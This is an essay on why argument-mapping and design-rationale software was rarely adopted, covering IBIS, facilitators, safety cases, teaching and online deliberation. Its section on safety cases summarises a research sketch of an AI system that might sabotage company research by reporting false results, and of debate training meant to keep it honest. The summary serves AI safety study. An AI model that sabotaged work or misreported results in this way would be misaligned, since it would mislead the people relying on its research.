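The designers in Karsenty's study got answers from a record that somebody else had written. Jonathan Grudin argued in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) that this split between writers and readers had caused much group software to fail. CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work. Grudin worked at MCC, the consortium where Conklin and Begeman built gIBIS.

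### Who does the work and who benefits

Grudin's simplest example is the automatic meeting scheduler. The organizer lists the attendees, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when all are free. In the 1980s managers had such calendars, usually because a secretary kept them up to date, but most of their subordinates did not. The program would treat a subordinate's whole week as free and book meetings at times they couldn't attend. Managers, who called most of the meetings, would have benefited from the program, but their staff would have had to maintain calendars they had no use for.

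Email avoided this problem because everyone both sends and receives it. Grudin doubted that voluntary effort would be enough for other group software, since a scheduler is pointless if many people ignore it. He didn't expect managers to compel people to use it either, because a company will rewrite job descriptions to make an expensive computer system succeed, but not for one small program. He argued that companies kept developing such programs because the managers who approved them could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves and overlooked the extra work for everyone else.

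Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, apply this argument to records of design reasoning. They call the failure to reduce the work required of the original designers a major shortcoming of the field. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* gives the same explanation, that the designer already knows how the design works and why, so writing it down helps only those who come later.

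As an invented example, suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to record why her team chose a file format. There is a 20% chance that a later engineer will need those reasons, and if so, the record will save him 5 hours. The average saving is therefore one hour. After subtracting the time spent writing the record, the team gains 30 minutes on average, but the engineer who writes it loses 30. If she records two decisions a week, she spends about 50 hours a year on them.

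If all the engineers wrote and read equally often, each would see a net benefit over time. But an engineer would benefit even more by reading other people's records and writing none. Email makes this much harder, because people who never write get few replies.

The team's gain also depends on whether the record contains what the later engineer needs. If the record saved only 41% of the expected time, matching the share of questions with answers in Karsenty's documents, the average saving would fall to about 25 minutes. Writing the record takes 30 minutes, so the team would lose about five minutes on average.

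Nobody knows which version of the example is closer to the truth. Burge wrote in *Design Rationale: Researching under Uncertainty* (2008) that after more than 30 years of research, it was still unclear whether a recorded rationale would be valuable enough to justify the effort of collecting it. Many research projects, perhaps most, had involved little or no empirical evaluation. The value of these records has hardly been measured, although enthusiasts tend to assume that they are valuable and that designers selfishly fail to provide them.

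Grudin's argument accounts for several of the results at MCC and elsewhere. McCall's physician, who was paid to build a network, built an enormous one. At MCC, many maps had one main author, who could use the map as private notes. The argument also fits the NCR trial, with the roles reversed. The team that wrote the structured minutes was content with them, but the neighbouring groups, who only had to read them, refused to. Grudin describes a similar imbalance in recorded voice messages, which are quick for the speaker but slow for the listener, who can't skim them. Readers of an IBIS outline likewise have to connect the pieces themselves.

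However, this argument doesn't explain why three of the Copenhagen student groups gave up on QOC during their own project, even though they were drawing the diagrams to help themselves. It also doesn't explain why the architects in McCall's second studio stopped giving reasons even though two other students were doing all the writing.

People also sometimes accept work that mainly helps others. Grudin's own example is documenting code. He thought programmers in the 1960s might have resented documenting their code for the people who would maintain it, but by 1988 most had learned to see this as part of the job. Their training and job descriptions had changed. It probably also helped that a code comment is a sentence or two of plain English, which the programmer doesn't have to classify.

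### When the writer is also the reader

In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall drew on their experience of building interactive systems and working with the users. They concluded that many unexpected problems arose because users were unwilling or unable to make structure explicit, a difficulty that can arise even when people write only for themselves. They gave four causes.

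One explanation is the cognitive overhead that Buckingham Shum and his colleagues saw on their tapes. Users may put up with it if the program is useful enough. In one of Shipman and Marshall's cases, people had to state which items depended on which, so that a program could check the dependencies. The same people did the work and received the benefit, but the checks weren't useful enough to justify the effort.

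Another cause is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't readily put into words. McCall's student, for example, didn't recognise his own reasoning until he saw the tapes. Paying him more or giving him a better program would not have done much to help him explain it while he was drawing.

The third cause is premature structure, where a program makes people commit to categories and links before their ideas are clear. Shipman and Marshall's example is NoteCards, a program developed at Xerox in the 1980s for keeping notes on electronic cards. Its users had to decide how much text belonged on a card, give the card a title and file it in a "filebox". These decisions are awkward for somebody who has just started reading about a subject and doesn't yet know which distinctions will matter. Grudin's argument explains little here, since people take notes mostly for their own use.

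Marshall then helped to build Aquanet, which let users define their own types of node and link. Users still tended to avoid the formal links and put related items next to each other on the screen, in lists and piles. This suggests that Rittel's choice of categories was not the only problem with IBIS. Putting items in a pile records only that they belong together, so users could work out the reason later or not at all.

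Finally, a structure that suits one person or task may not suit another. In the file-format conversation, "Finance staff cannot easily open JSON" is an argument against JSON. For a colleague planning next year's staff training, it describes a problem to solve, which would make it an issue. Neither classification is wrong, but people sharing a map have to choose one. This may be why gIBIS users kept disagreeing about types even though they understood the rules.

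Shipman and Marshall were interpreting experience, some of it with systems they had built. They had no comparison groups, so their paper can't show which of the four causes matters most. But as system-builders, they had little reason to want to find that users resist formal structure. Their cases also extend well beyond argument maps, which suggests that IBIS users' difficulties are part of a more general problem.

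### Why the timing never works

For a design team, these causes combine into the capture problem, which the NCR team only partly solved. Horner and Atwood explain why there is no good moment to write, so a team can't avoid the problem through better timing.

If designers record their reasons while they work, they take attention away from the design. This distraction is worst when something has gone wrong, which is also when their reasoning is most worth having. If they wait until the work is finished, they have forgotten some of the options they considered, and some of the people involved may have left. Taking notes only at meetings is less disruptive, but it misses the many questions designers settle in corridors or over lunch.

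Unspoken objections are another difficulty. Someone who dislikes a proposal may say nothing to avoid a confrontation. Colleagues who know the person may still understand the objection, but a record of what people said won't contain it.

Writers also can't tell what a later reader will ask. Recording everything is endless work, but if they select, they will probably leave out something a reader needs. The engineer in the invented example had only one decision to write up and knew which it was, whereas a real designer makes dozens of small choices a day, most of which will never interest anybody.

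### Software, training and sales

Poor software explains some of the early trouble with argument maps, and their builders hoped that better software would solve the problem. Clerical work on typewriters overwhelmed McCall's team, and gIBIS users found a badly divided map hard to repair. As late as 2007, Hooey and Foyle's *Requirements for a Design Rationale Capture Tool to Support NASA's Complex Systems* said that engineers rarely recorded design decisions systematically because no adequate tools existed. It also said that the available tools took too much time and gave designers little motivation to use them. Better software would solve only part of those problems.

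But poor software can't explain the trouble in trials that used hardly any software, such as NCR's plain-text minutes and the whiteboard session on the gas jet.

A richer notation would fill some of the gaps in IBIS, such as its lack of goals and conditions, but it would also demand more of the user. Buckingham Shum (1997), in *Representing Hard-to-Formalise, Contextualised, Multidisciplinary, Organisational Knowledge*, argued that finer categories increase cognitive overhead in live use. They also remove a useful vagueness. His example of an argument that matters but is very hard to formalise is "this would position us well for the next funding initiative". In IBIS, users can record that remark simply as an argument in favour. A notation that required them to specify which goal it served, and how well, would delay the meeting.

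Too little training is a better explanation for the gas-jet seminar, whose members were beginners. Grudin mentions that two researchers, Carasik and Grantham, attributed one group's rejection of The Coordinator largely to the effort of learning it. The Coordinator was a message program that asked people to label what they sent as, for example, a request or a promise. But some of the Copenhagen students still had trouble despite weeks of classes and practice with QOC, as did some of the MCC researchers despite a year with gIBIS. More training would surely have helped many users, but it would also have added to the work somebody has to do before seeing any benefit.

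Poor sales might explain why most offices never had an argument mapping tool, but not why people who had one stopped using it. QuestMap, the commercial descendant of gIBIS, was on sale by 1997, but a small company with an unfamiliar product can easily fail to find customers.

In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (2003), Palen and Grudin distinguish between deploying software (making it available) and adopting it (individuals starting to use it). Companies widely deployed electronic calendars in the 1980s. At one company that had developed such a calendar, executives, managers and secretaries used it, but only about one in four of the other staff did. QOC is an even clearer case because anyone with a pencil can draw a QOC diagram, so poor sales can't explain why none of the gas-jet designers who answered the follow-up had used it again.

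### Reasons people would rather not record

A different explanation is that some people don't want a record of their reasoning. Grudin expected resistance to any group decision system that recorded things a participant would rather keep inside the meeting, or that prevented private lobbying.

He also tells a story, passed on by a colleague, about a project management program. After an employee reported a priority problem, the program began sending him requests for progress reports to be forwarded to the chief executive. Staff soon stopped reporting priority problems. When the program detected that they had stopped using it, they wrote small programs that occasionally opened the files and changed the dates. The company eventually withdrew the project management program.

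Horner and Atwood list several reasons why designers deliberately leave things out of the record. They may have departed from the official procedure, may fear that a politically awkward consideration will harm them later, or may not want colleagues to examine every rejected idea after the project has gone wrong. Buckingham Shum makes the same point with a mock letter in which management tells staff about an "intellectual audit" of their department. He asks whether employees trust such a system and who controls what it holds about them.

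If this explanation is right, the records should contain the decisions but few of the reasons. The gaps in the MCC database fit this pattern, but they may have more innocent causes. The explanation seems most plausible for the IBIS pilots in parliaments and ministries, where a written argument can be politically dangerous. It seems least plausible for the students working on a tourist map, who had nothing to hide and struggled anyway. The MIT researchers also observe that designers are often delighted to describe the interesting parts of their designs to one another.

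The trials were a poor test of whether reluctance to leave a record put users off. They mostly took place in laboratories, classrooms and seminars, where people could safely be candid, and people who conceal their reasons are unlikely to admit it on a questionnaire. This reluctance may therefore matter more in ordinary workplaces than the research suggests.

### Does most software for groups fail anyway?

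A sceptic could reply that the low adoption of argument mapping tools needs no special explanation, because Palen and Grudin say that most applications for groups have failed commercially. One of Grudin's examples from 1988 is software that let people query a database in ordinary English. More than fifty companies had entered that field, at a total cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and none of the ventures had made a profit by 1985.

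The five failed IBIS pilots of the 1970s are much weaker evidence against the method than they first appear if most new group systems fail whatever their design. If the failure rate were four in five, which is only a guess, all five pilots would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The sceptic is right about counts of failed products and pilots, but the case against argument maps also rests on what people did and said while using them. A high failure rate for software in general doesn't explain why the designers at the gas-jet seminar argued about categories. That failure rate also has causes, including the one Grudin identified. Argument maps therefore seem to have failed partly for reasons they shared with other software. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that something is uniquely wrong with mapping arguments.

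Failure can also be temporary. In a 1991 survey, researchers, developers and users judged group calendars to be the most widely available of ten kinds of group software and the least likely to have much effect. A few years later, *Why Groupware Succeeds* (Grudin and Palen, 1995) reported that nearly everyone at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems was using them, although no manager had ordered it. Grudin and Palen chose these companies because they had heard that people there used calendars heavily, so the study doesn't show how common such success was.

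The newer calendars had more features for individual users, and they worked with email. Every employee's computer was on the company network, and once enough people kept a calendar online, their colleagues came under pressure to do the same. Grudin's 1988 prediction that voluntary use would probably not be enough was wrong. His diagnosis held up better, because use spread after calendars became worth keeping for their owners.

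The same thing may be less likely to happen with argument maps. Nearly everyone already knew how to keep a calendar on paper, but very few people draw diagrams of their arguments for their own purposes, so a program for doing it has no existing habit to build on.

### Writing first and structuring later

Grudin advised giving every user a direct benefit, and either reducing the extra work or rewarding people for doing it. Shipman and Marshall proposed a more specific remedy, incremental formalisation, in which people write freely first and gradually turn the text into typed items and links.

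In the file-format case, the team would type the five remarks as they came. A month later, someone reopening the question could mark Ben's remark about finance as an argument against JSON, link it to the question of who reads the files, and leave the other remarks alone unless she needed them. By then she would know which distinctions mattered, so she would be less likely to choose the wrong ones.

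Shipman and Marshall also wanted programs to help with this. A program might suggest a structure for the user to accept or correct, or detect one the user has never declared, such as a pile of related notes on the screen. They added that designers and users should agree on what the structure is for, which doesn't require software.

The remedy deals well with premature structure, and it moves most of the overhead away from the busiest moment. But it does little about Grudin's problem. Once the team has chosen a format, its members have even less reason to tidy their notes. The colleague who arrives later does have a reason, but she wasn't in the room and may not be able to tell whether Ben's "forget JSON" was a firm objection or a passing grumble.

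Horner and Atwood point out that free text is easier to write than structured text but harder to search. If searching takes too much work, readers stop using the record, and then designers stop adding to it. The obvious solution is for a program to structure the text. Software in the 1990s couldn't do this, but language models may be able to.

Horner and Atwood concluded, more drastically, that a tool should serve a single purpose, since helping designers think often conflicts with informing distant readers. They argued that designers understand their own problem better than any later reader will, so research should concentrate on supporting designers, if necessary with conversations and sketches that nobody keeps. That would mean giving up much of what had drawn software researchers to IBIS.

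### The causes that survive

Poor software, short training and weak sales all made matters worse, but people also gave up where none of these applied. Six causes remain, roughly in order of how well the evidence supports them:

1. Cognitive overhead. Dividing, classifying, naming and linking ideas takes attention away from the work, even for people who are writing for themselves. The taped studies show this directly.
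2. Premature structure. People have to choose categories and links before they know what they think, and bad early choices are costly to undo.
3. Unequal benefit. The person who does the structuring often isn't the one who gains from it. This fits most of the workplace trials, although the size of the gain is largely unknown.
4. Structure that doesn't travel. A map that suits its author or its original task may not suit other people or later tasks, and many readers would rather have prose.
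5. Tacit knowledge. Skilled people can't always state their reasons, particularly while they are absorbed in the work. The best evidence comes from a small number of architecture students.
6. Reluctance to leave a record. People may withhold reasons that others could later use against them. This is plausible wherever the stakes are high, but the trials hardly tested it.

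## Where argument maps lasted: facilitators, safety cases and classrooms

Most of these causes affect whoever has to turn talk into labelled items and links. Jeff Conklin, who built gIBIS with Michael Begeman, came to think that one trained person should do all that work while everyone else in the meeting talked as usual. He developed the idea in the 1990s while advising users of QuestMap, the commercial successor to gIBIS.

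### QuestMap at Southern California Edison

QuestMap, a Windows program launched in the early 1990s, combined IBIS maps with a database a group could share. It could show the same node in several maps, so a correction made in one appeared in all of them. Conklin and colleagues report that most users never understood or used this feature. They describe a few isolated cases of long and serious use, but the product eventually went off the market.

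The longest of these was at Southern California Edison, an electricity company. According to CogNexus Institute's *Articles & Research by Jeff Conklin*, about 50 people in the company's Environmental Affairs division used QuestMap continuously for ten years. This easily passes the test of adoption, since they had not made the tool and kept using it long after any novelty had worn off. Some of them also worked on maps outside meetings, over the office network, which Conklin and colleagues describe as unusual. But the 50 may include people who only watched someone else draw maps, and the case was reported by Conklin, who founded the institute and taught the method.

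### What the facilitator does

In Dialogue Mapping, a trained facilitator draws an IBIS map on a shared screen during a meeting. Conklin published a book on it in 2005. *Dialogue Mapping* (2009), a long review by the blogger Kailash Awati on Eight to Late, describes the procedure. The conversation about file formats can show how it works.

Suppose a facilitator called Dana runs that meeting. She has already written "Which format should the export use?" at the left of the screen, and the map will grow to the right. Ana proposes CSV, so Dana adds it. Ben says, "Until somebody types a comma in the notes field again." Dana guesses this is an objection to CSV, types "A comma in the notes field breaks the file" and asks Ben whether that is what he means. Dana can only listen to one person at a time, so if Chloe starts talking, Dana asks her to wait until Ben has accepted or corrected the wording.

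Conklin calls these steps (listen, guess, write, check) the listening cycle. Checking often means interrupting the speaker, and he tells facilitators to do it anyway. This slows the meeting down, which he considers an advantage because it gives people time to read the screen and think.

Dana also has to recognise different kinds of question. When Ben says that the choice depends on who will read the files, she adds "Who will read the files?" to the map. This is a factual question, one of Conklin's seven types, so she can ask somebody to phone the finance department rather than leave the group to guess. Someone may say that the team shouldn't be exporting customer records at all. Conklin compares such a remark to a grenade, because it attacks the question everybody else is trying to answer. Dana records it as another question. If the group takes it up, she can put it to the left of the original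 one, as the new starting point.

The group records a decision by agreeing to mark one of the ideas on the map. Conklin thinks the best decision is the one with the broadest and deepest commitment behind it. As in gIBIS, the mark does not show the reasons for the choice.

The people in the room benefit immediately. This was Buckingham Shum and colleagues' answer to Grudin's point about who does the work and who gains. Ben can see that Dana has understood him, so he has less reason to repeat himself. An objection to an item on the screen also sounds less like an attack on the person who proposed it. Buckingham Shum and colleagues say that after a while people become noticeably unhappy if the facilitator leaves their remarks off the map, because a remark on the screen is harder to ignore when the group decides. Mapping the discussion also produces a record for later readers as a by-product.

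However, Dialogue Mapping gets around the capture problem only by slowing the meeting and employing something like a scribe. Conklin and colleagues reply that the facilitator is central to the method, not a patch. This is reasonable, but it gives up the 1980s hope that designers would map their own discussions. It is closer to the demonstration Engelbart imagined in 1962, in which Joe, a practised operator, made the links.

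It also gives Dana a good deal of power, since she chooses the words and decides what counts as an objection. Conklin advises against the method when a manager has already made the decision, and suggests turning the screen off when a meeting becomes highly emotional or personal. This advice fits poorly with the claim that maps calm conflict, because wicked problems often involve such quarrels. The facilitator has to judge during the meeting whether the map is calming people down or giving them something new to fight over.

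### How hard it is to learn

CogNexus Institute's *Executive Summary for Dialogue Mapping* promises facilitation techniques "that anyone can learn". Conklin and colleagues estimated in 2003 that reaching expert level takes three to six months, but thought a two-day course was enough to start using the method at work.

Awati's experience at his own workplace was less encouraging. In Eight to Late's *Making sense of sensemaking* (2011), he reports that colleagues liked the meetings he mapped, and some learned the notation and tried it in their own meetings. Most of them gave up after a session or two. One said it was too hard to build a coherent map while following the discussion. They were willing, had seen the method work and had a practitioner nearby, so this is quite strong evidence that the facilitator's skill matters more than the notation.

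Eugene Eric Kim, a software consultant, kept mapping meetings after a difficult start. *Rearchitecting a Software Platform* (Kim, 2002) describes seven meetings that he mapped at TeamSphere, a small games company in San Francisco, after taking Conklin's two-day course. He asked the staff to send in questions a week before the first meeting and received 99. The mapping went well for an hour, but then the single map became so crowded that he spent too much time moving old nodes to make room for new ones. He had to reorganise the map afterwards. He improved only after watching Conklin facilitate a real meeting and learning to prepare a separate map for each topic.

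According to Kim, the staff never needed an explanation of IBIS, and they considered one another's ideas more seriously because the map didn't show whose they were. In one session he asked the chief executive to list marketing problems without solving them. After ten minutes the executive complained that he couldn't, because he kept feeling he had to answer the questions on the screen. But he also kept returning to the same few issues, which led to an insight that changed the project's direction.

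The maps contained few arguments. After Kim reorganised the first one, it had 187 nodes: 96 issues, 79 ideas and only 12 arguments. At most 13% of the 524 nodes in the final set could have been arguments. Kim's group mostly used IBIS to collect questions and possible answers. The problem itself may partly explain this, since Kim considered it large but well understood, and therefore not wicked. In a later post, *visual modeling*, he describes centring weekly meetings on a map while a group worked out the scope of a project. He then turned the map into an ordinary design document and had no plans to return to the mapping software.

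### Bell Atlantic and the retreat from argument

Albert Selvin's group at Bell Atlantic, an American telephone company, helped teams of five to ten engineers, technicians and managers to redesign the way they worked. In *Supporting Collaborative Analysis and Design with Hypertext Functionality*, Selvin admits that the first attempts with IBIS software went badly. Users produced long, unusable strings of positions and arguments. Inexperienced facilitators fell so far behind the conversation that they gave up, and most couldn't choose between the types of node and link quickly enough. Selvin also views the NCR trial less favourably than its admirers do, saying that IBIS seemed to work there only because a scribe spent an enormous amount of time on it.

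From 1993 Selvin's group developed Conversational Modeling, which kept the facilitator and the questions but made most of the notation optional. The facilitator worked from a template, a list of questions prepared for each kind of subject. The template for a job such as switch engineer might include questions about which reports the engineer uses and whom the engineer has to talk to. Each answer became a node that the team could reuse in other maps, so a report that caused trouble for three departments appeared in the maps of all three. People could still argue for and against proposals, but Selvin writes that argument was not central to the technique.

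The telephone company used it in more than 20 projects from 1994. Selvin, who had helped create the technique, reports informal interviews with about a quarter of the participants in four early projects, which would be only five to ten people if the teams were of the usual size. They were enthusiastic, though one recalled being frustrated at first: "You thought you were through, out would come another question." The company kept paying for these meetings for several years, which is better evidence than the interviews that the meetings were useful for something. But neither the interviews nor the company's continued spending shows that people had become willing to map arguments.

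### What became of Compendium

Selvin, Conklin, Buckingham Shum and others combined the two approaches in Compendium, a program and a way of running meetings. Groups used it, for example, to plan for the year 2000 computer bug and to study how astronauts had worked on the Apollo missions. It could turn a map into a requirements document or a data flow diagram, so colleagues elsewhere didn't have to read the map. This dealt with the problem NCR's neighbouring groups had raised when they asked for prose.

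By late 2005, Buckingham Shum and colleagues counted over 3,500 downloads and more than 100 projects in ten years. Both figures come from the developers. A download doesn't show that anyone used the tool, and 100 projects in ten years is about ten a year across all users. The team acknowledged that the evidence was often anecdotal because it came from practitioners with no interest in writing research papers. They also said that by no means everyone who took the two-day course went on to use the method at work.

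The Open University, which developed Compendium, now describes it in the past tense. Its archive page, adapted from an article by Buckingham Shum (2007), *Compendium*, says that the main research projects ran from 2002 until about 2007. The developers released the source code in 2009, and in 2012 some users set up a version called CompendiumNG to maintain it. There were also several more specialised offshoots, including one that gave design students a much simpler screen and another that helped teachers plan lessons, with argument icons as an optional extra. Many people also used Compendium on their own to organise documents, links and notes.

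The program therefore lasted longest as a flexible tool for arranging things on a screen, much like Aquanet before it.

### Why safety engineers draw arguments

Safety engineers have a stronger reason than most people to write their arguments down, because their work can require a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Emmet and Cleland (2002), in *Graphical Notations, Narratives and Persuasion*, report that Britain required one for military systems, offshore oil, railways, civil aviation and nuclear power.

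The usual safety-case diagrams descend from Toulmin's. One notation has claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claim, roughly as Toulmin's warrant does. For a train, the claim might be that the brakes will stop it within a certain distance, and the evidence might be a set of test results. The argument would have to explain why tests on a dry track in May are relevant to braking on wet leaves in November. Specialists who write safety cases get plenty of practice at this step, and regulators will ask about the gap between the test and the real railway.

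Emmet and Cleland worked for Adelard, a London safety consultancy that wrote an editor called ASCE for its own staff and then sold it to others. In ASCE, every node in the diagram opens into a text document with headings, tables and pictures. Emmet and Cleland thought that prose alone tends to obscure the argument, while a diagram alone gives readers too little to judge it by. The text can also hold the conditions and doubts that IBIS users had to fit into a label or leave out.

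Users of safety-case tools such as ASCE, unlike Aquanet's users, did use typed links. Emmet and Cleland suggest two reasons: links in a safety argument have a more definite meaning, and most people in the industry accept the need for safety cases. ASCE also fills in link types automatically and lets users break the rules while they work, then check later for unsupported claims and circular arguments. This avoids much of the problem of premature structure. Knowing their main claim from the start probably also helps the engineers, whereas a design team may still be arguing about what the question is.

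Drawing the map for a safety case takes little time compared with the rest of the work. Emmet and Cleland say that the safety case for a whole aircraft may take 50 person-years, and some of their users' networks had several hundred nodes. Labelling and linking 500 nodes at an extra hour each would take about a third of a person-year, or less than 1% of the 50. At TeamSphere, an hour per node would have taken up all of Kim's three-month contract.

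Users also cared more about printing and appearance than Adelard had expected. On reflection, Emmet and Cleland realised that the engineers needed the result to look professional because they had to pass it on to managers and customers.

Adelard was describing its own product. Also, regulators required the argument but mostly left the format open, so engineers could write it in a word processor, as they traditionally had. Because the safety case was mandatory, only the choice to use a diagram editor for it counts as voluntary adoption.

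A requirement also can't make people reason well. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. When people have to argue for a conclusion they know in advance, they can easily end up just looking for evidence that supports it.

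### A safety case for an AI system

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have borrowed the format. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developers train the system through debate, in which a second AI system points out flaws in its answers. The safety case then rests on four claims:

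1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest after the company starts using it.
4. The company uses it in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

The argument needs all four claims to be true. If, for illustration, each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66% (0.9⁴). It is therefore useful to state the claims separately, so that a reader impressed by evidence for the first can see that it doesn't support the third.

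Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch and use it to identify research that would have to succeed before anyone could make the case properly. This is a good use of a structured argument. It was also fairly undemanding, because a few specialists wrote it for readers who already wanted to know where the gaps were, and nobody had to map a live discussion. A company arguing for the release of its own product would be more like the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case.

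### Maps in the classroom

Students draw argument maps because a teacher asks them to, and, unusually for argument mapping, the people doing the work are also the ones meant to benefit. Some of the best evidence comes from a twelve-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton, which Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied in *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*. The students used software to map arguments from philosophy texts, worked through problem sets and received individual comments. Before and after the course, they answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

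The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). If scores follow a normal distribution, that advantage would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 76th percentile. This is a large effect for one course, and the test did not involve drawing maps, so the students had learned something that carried over. In an earlier study at the University of Melbourne, van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004) found gains of about 0.8 standard deviations over a semester of mapping practice. They compared these gains mainly with published results for other courses.

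The main objection to crediting the maps is that intensive practice might explain most of the Princeton students' gain. They spent twelve weeks taking difficult arguments apart and getting personal feedback, and the comparison students did not have an equivalent course without maps. The study also did not assign students to the two groups at random. The maps may still have contributed by making the practice possible, since a teacher can spot a misplaced premise much faster in a diagram than in an essay.

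In a less successful trial, Chad Carr (2003) had law students build legal arguments with QuestMap, and they did no better on a practice examination than classmates who worked without it. This suggests the software adds little unless the teaching around it is good.

None of these results shows that students kept drawing maps after the course. That hardly matters in teaching, because a student who has learned to notice a missing premise has benefited even if they never open the program again. A design team, by contrast, uses the maps as a record, so it has to keep drawing them.

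### Keeping the reasons without the network

Many software teams have meanwhile taken up a much simpler kind of design rationale. Michael Nygard (2011), in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, proposed that developers write a page or two about each important decision and keep it with the code. The file-format decision might look like this:

- **Title:** Export customer records as CSV
- **Status:** Accepted
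- **Context:** The finance staff will read the files in Excel. Commas in the notes field have broken exports before.
- **Decision:** We will use CSV and put quotation marks around all text.
- **Consequences:** The files cannot hold nested records. If another department needs them, we will have to reconsider.

This record is ordinary prose and states the decision, unlike the IBIS map of the same discussion. A developer writes it after the team has decided, when it is much easier to see what mattered. If the team later changes its mind, members mark the old record as superseded and write a new one.

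But the record leaves out most of the argument. It doesn't mention JSON, because Nygard's template has no heading for rejected options, though some later templates do. It also doesn't show that nobody answered Chloe's question about nested records. A reader can learn why the team chose CSV, but not whether the team thought hard enough about it.

These records reduce the writer's work without changing who benefits from it, so Grudin's problem should still limit their use, and apparently it does. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher et al., 2023) found that about half of the public GitHub projects with such records had only one to five of them. Many teams seem to have tried the practice and stopped. But the number of projects using the records was growing every year, unlike the number using IBIS.

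### Who was paid, who was told to, and who wrote it up

In nearly all of the longer-lived cases, people had a reason to draw maps besides helping future readers. Facilitators did it as part of their job, safety engineers had to satisfy a regulator, and students had to satisfy a teacher. Decision records are the exception, and they survive because they take very little effort. Southern California Edison is harder to classify, because its 50 users may have included many who mapped without help.

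The pattern may partly reflect who publishes. Consultants write up successful projects to attract clients, regulated industries produce thousands of documents, and teachers can collect data by testing their students. People who use Compendium to sort out their own thoughts usually leave no trace in the literature, and neither do facilitators who fail. Selvin described his group's early failures only after it had a success to report, and Awati's colleagues appear in the record only because Awati mentioned them in a blog post about something else.

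However, selective reporting is a poor explanation for the lack of reports of groups mapping their own arguments unaided. Researchers had wanted this result since the 1980s, and Conklin and Selvin both started with tools meant to produce it. Either would surely have been glad to report success, but both turned to facilitators instead.

This explains the facilitators' apparent success much better. Buckingham Shum and colleagues admit that some people who took the two-day course never used the method at work, but they don't say how many. If most of the people who took the course gave up within a year, as Awati's colleagues gave up within a session or two, hiring a facilitator works mainly for groups that can find one of the few people who are good at the method.

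## Online deliberation platforms and their users

A facilitator can map a discussion among twenty people in a room, but not among thousands online. Platform designers therefore went back to asking participants to label their own remarks, and tried to make the labels easier to use.

### The Open Meeting

In December 1994, Vice President Al Gore's staff invited US government workers to spend two weeks online discussing proposed reforms, such as giving offices credit cards for small purchases. In *The Open Meeting*, Hurwitz and Mallery describe the system they built for this at MIT. Fewer than half of the people who registered had a web browser, so the system also worked by email.

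A participant picked a proposal or someone else's comment, and the system offered only the types of reply that its rules allowed there. The seven types were agreement, disagreement, question, answer, alternative, qualification ("yes, but") and a report of a promising practice. A question could receive only an answer. Participants who agreed had to give a reason. Nobody could comment on the executive summaries, because the project's leaders had already approved them. Volunteer moderators read each comment before it appeared, and accepted 1,013 of 1,300.

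These types are closer to everyday speech than "issue" and "position" are. Participants also had specific proposals in front of them, so, unlike the mapper of the file-format conversation, they didn't have to work out what the question was. Hurwitz and Mallery at first reported almost no wrong labels. But *Managing Large Scale On-line Discussions*, a later paper of theirs, reports that in a sample of the comments, participants had labelled some qualifications as agreements, perhaps because they didn't want to seem unsupportive. Only three comments carried the "qualification" label, although the Open Meeting offered it for conditions that IBIS had no place for, such as Ben's remark that the choice of format depends on who reads the files.

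Most of those who registered never wrote anything:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Registered | over 4,200 |
| Opened the meeting | over 3,000 |
| Went past the welcome pages | about 2,000 |
| Read the discussions | about 1,000 |
| Wrote a comment that moderators accepted | 290 |

Only about 7% of registered users posted anything. Among those who reached the discussions, though, Hurwitz and Mallery found that a larger share posted than was usual in internet newsgroups. These users asked one another 167 questions but posted only 37 answers, so at least 130 questions went unanswered.

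Hurwitz and Mallery largely credited the participants for the orderly discussion. About 60% were supervisors, nearly half had a master's degree or more, and most were used to meetings and policy reviews. But one union steward posted scores of comments about working conditions until a moderator privately suggested that he would get more attention by posting fewer. Hurwitz and Mallery concluded that cultural diversity would be a bigger problem for such systems than large numbers of participants.

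Hurwitz and Mallery also admitted that the Open Meeting's rules, like those of IBIS, provided no way to end a discussion. They thought a later version would need motions to close debate and hold votes. They say that the discussions won support for the proposals and helped refine them, and that the project's leaders picked out some ideas for further examination. But they give no example of a proposal that changed as a result.

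### How the Deliberatorium works

Mark Klein of MIT has been developing the Deliberatorium since 2007. It follows IBIS fairly closely, with issues, ideas (which Rittel called positions) and arguments, but it also lets arguments respond to other arguments. Authors have to split what they want to say into single points, check that nobody has already made them, and put each one on the right branch of a shared map. Other users can then rate each point. Someone who disagrees with a post should add a counterargument rather than change the original wording.

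At first, only moderators can see a new post. According to MIT's description of the system, then called Collaboratorium, they check whether the post makes one point and is in the correct place. They can move posts and delete clearly inappropriate ones, but they don't judge whether a point is right. If Ben had typed "If it's finance they'll want Excel, so forget JSON", a moderator would probably have asked him to split it up. So the moderator does part of a facilitator's job, but only after the author has tried to do it.

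In the first large trial, 220 master's students at the University of Naples spent three weeks discussing what use Italy should make of biofuels. *Supporting Collaborative Deliberation Using a Large-Scale Argumentation System* (Iandoli and Klein, 2008) gave preliminary results, and Klein later described the trial on the website Management Innovation eXchange. The students wrote nearly 2,000 posts, and subject experts judged the map remarkably comprehensive. The share of posts that students structured correctly rose from about two-thirds at the start to about 85% by the end. Moderators therefore had to correct between about 300 and 670 posts, though most needed only a simple fix, such as changing "idea" to "pro".

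The improvement suggests that practice helps with classification, which the one-hour studies of QOC could not show. But engineering students are probably better at classifying than most people, and their university had asked them to take part.

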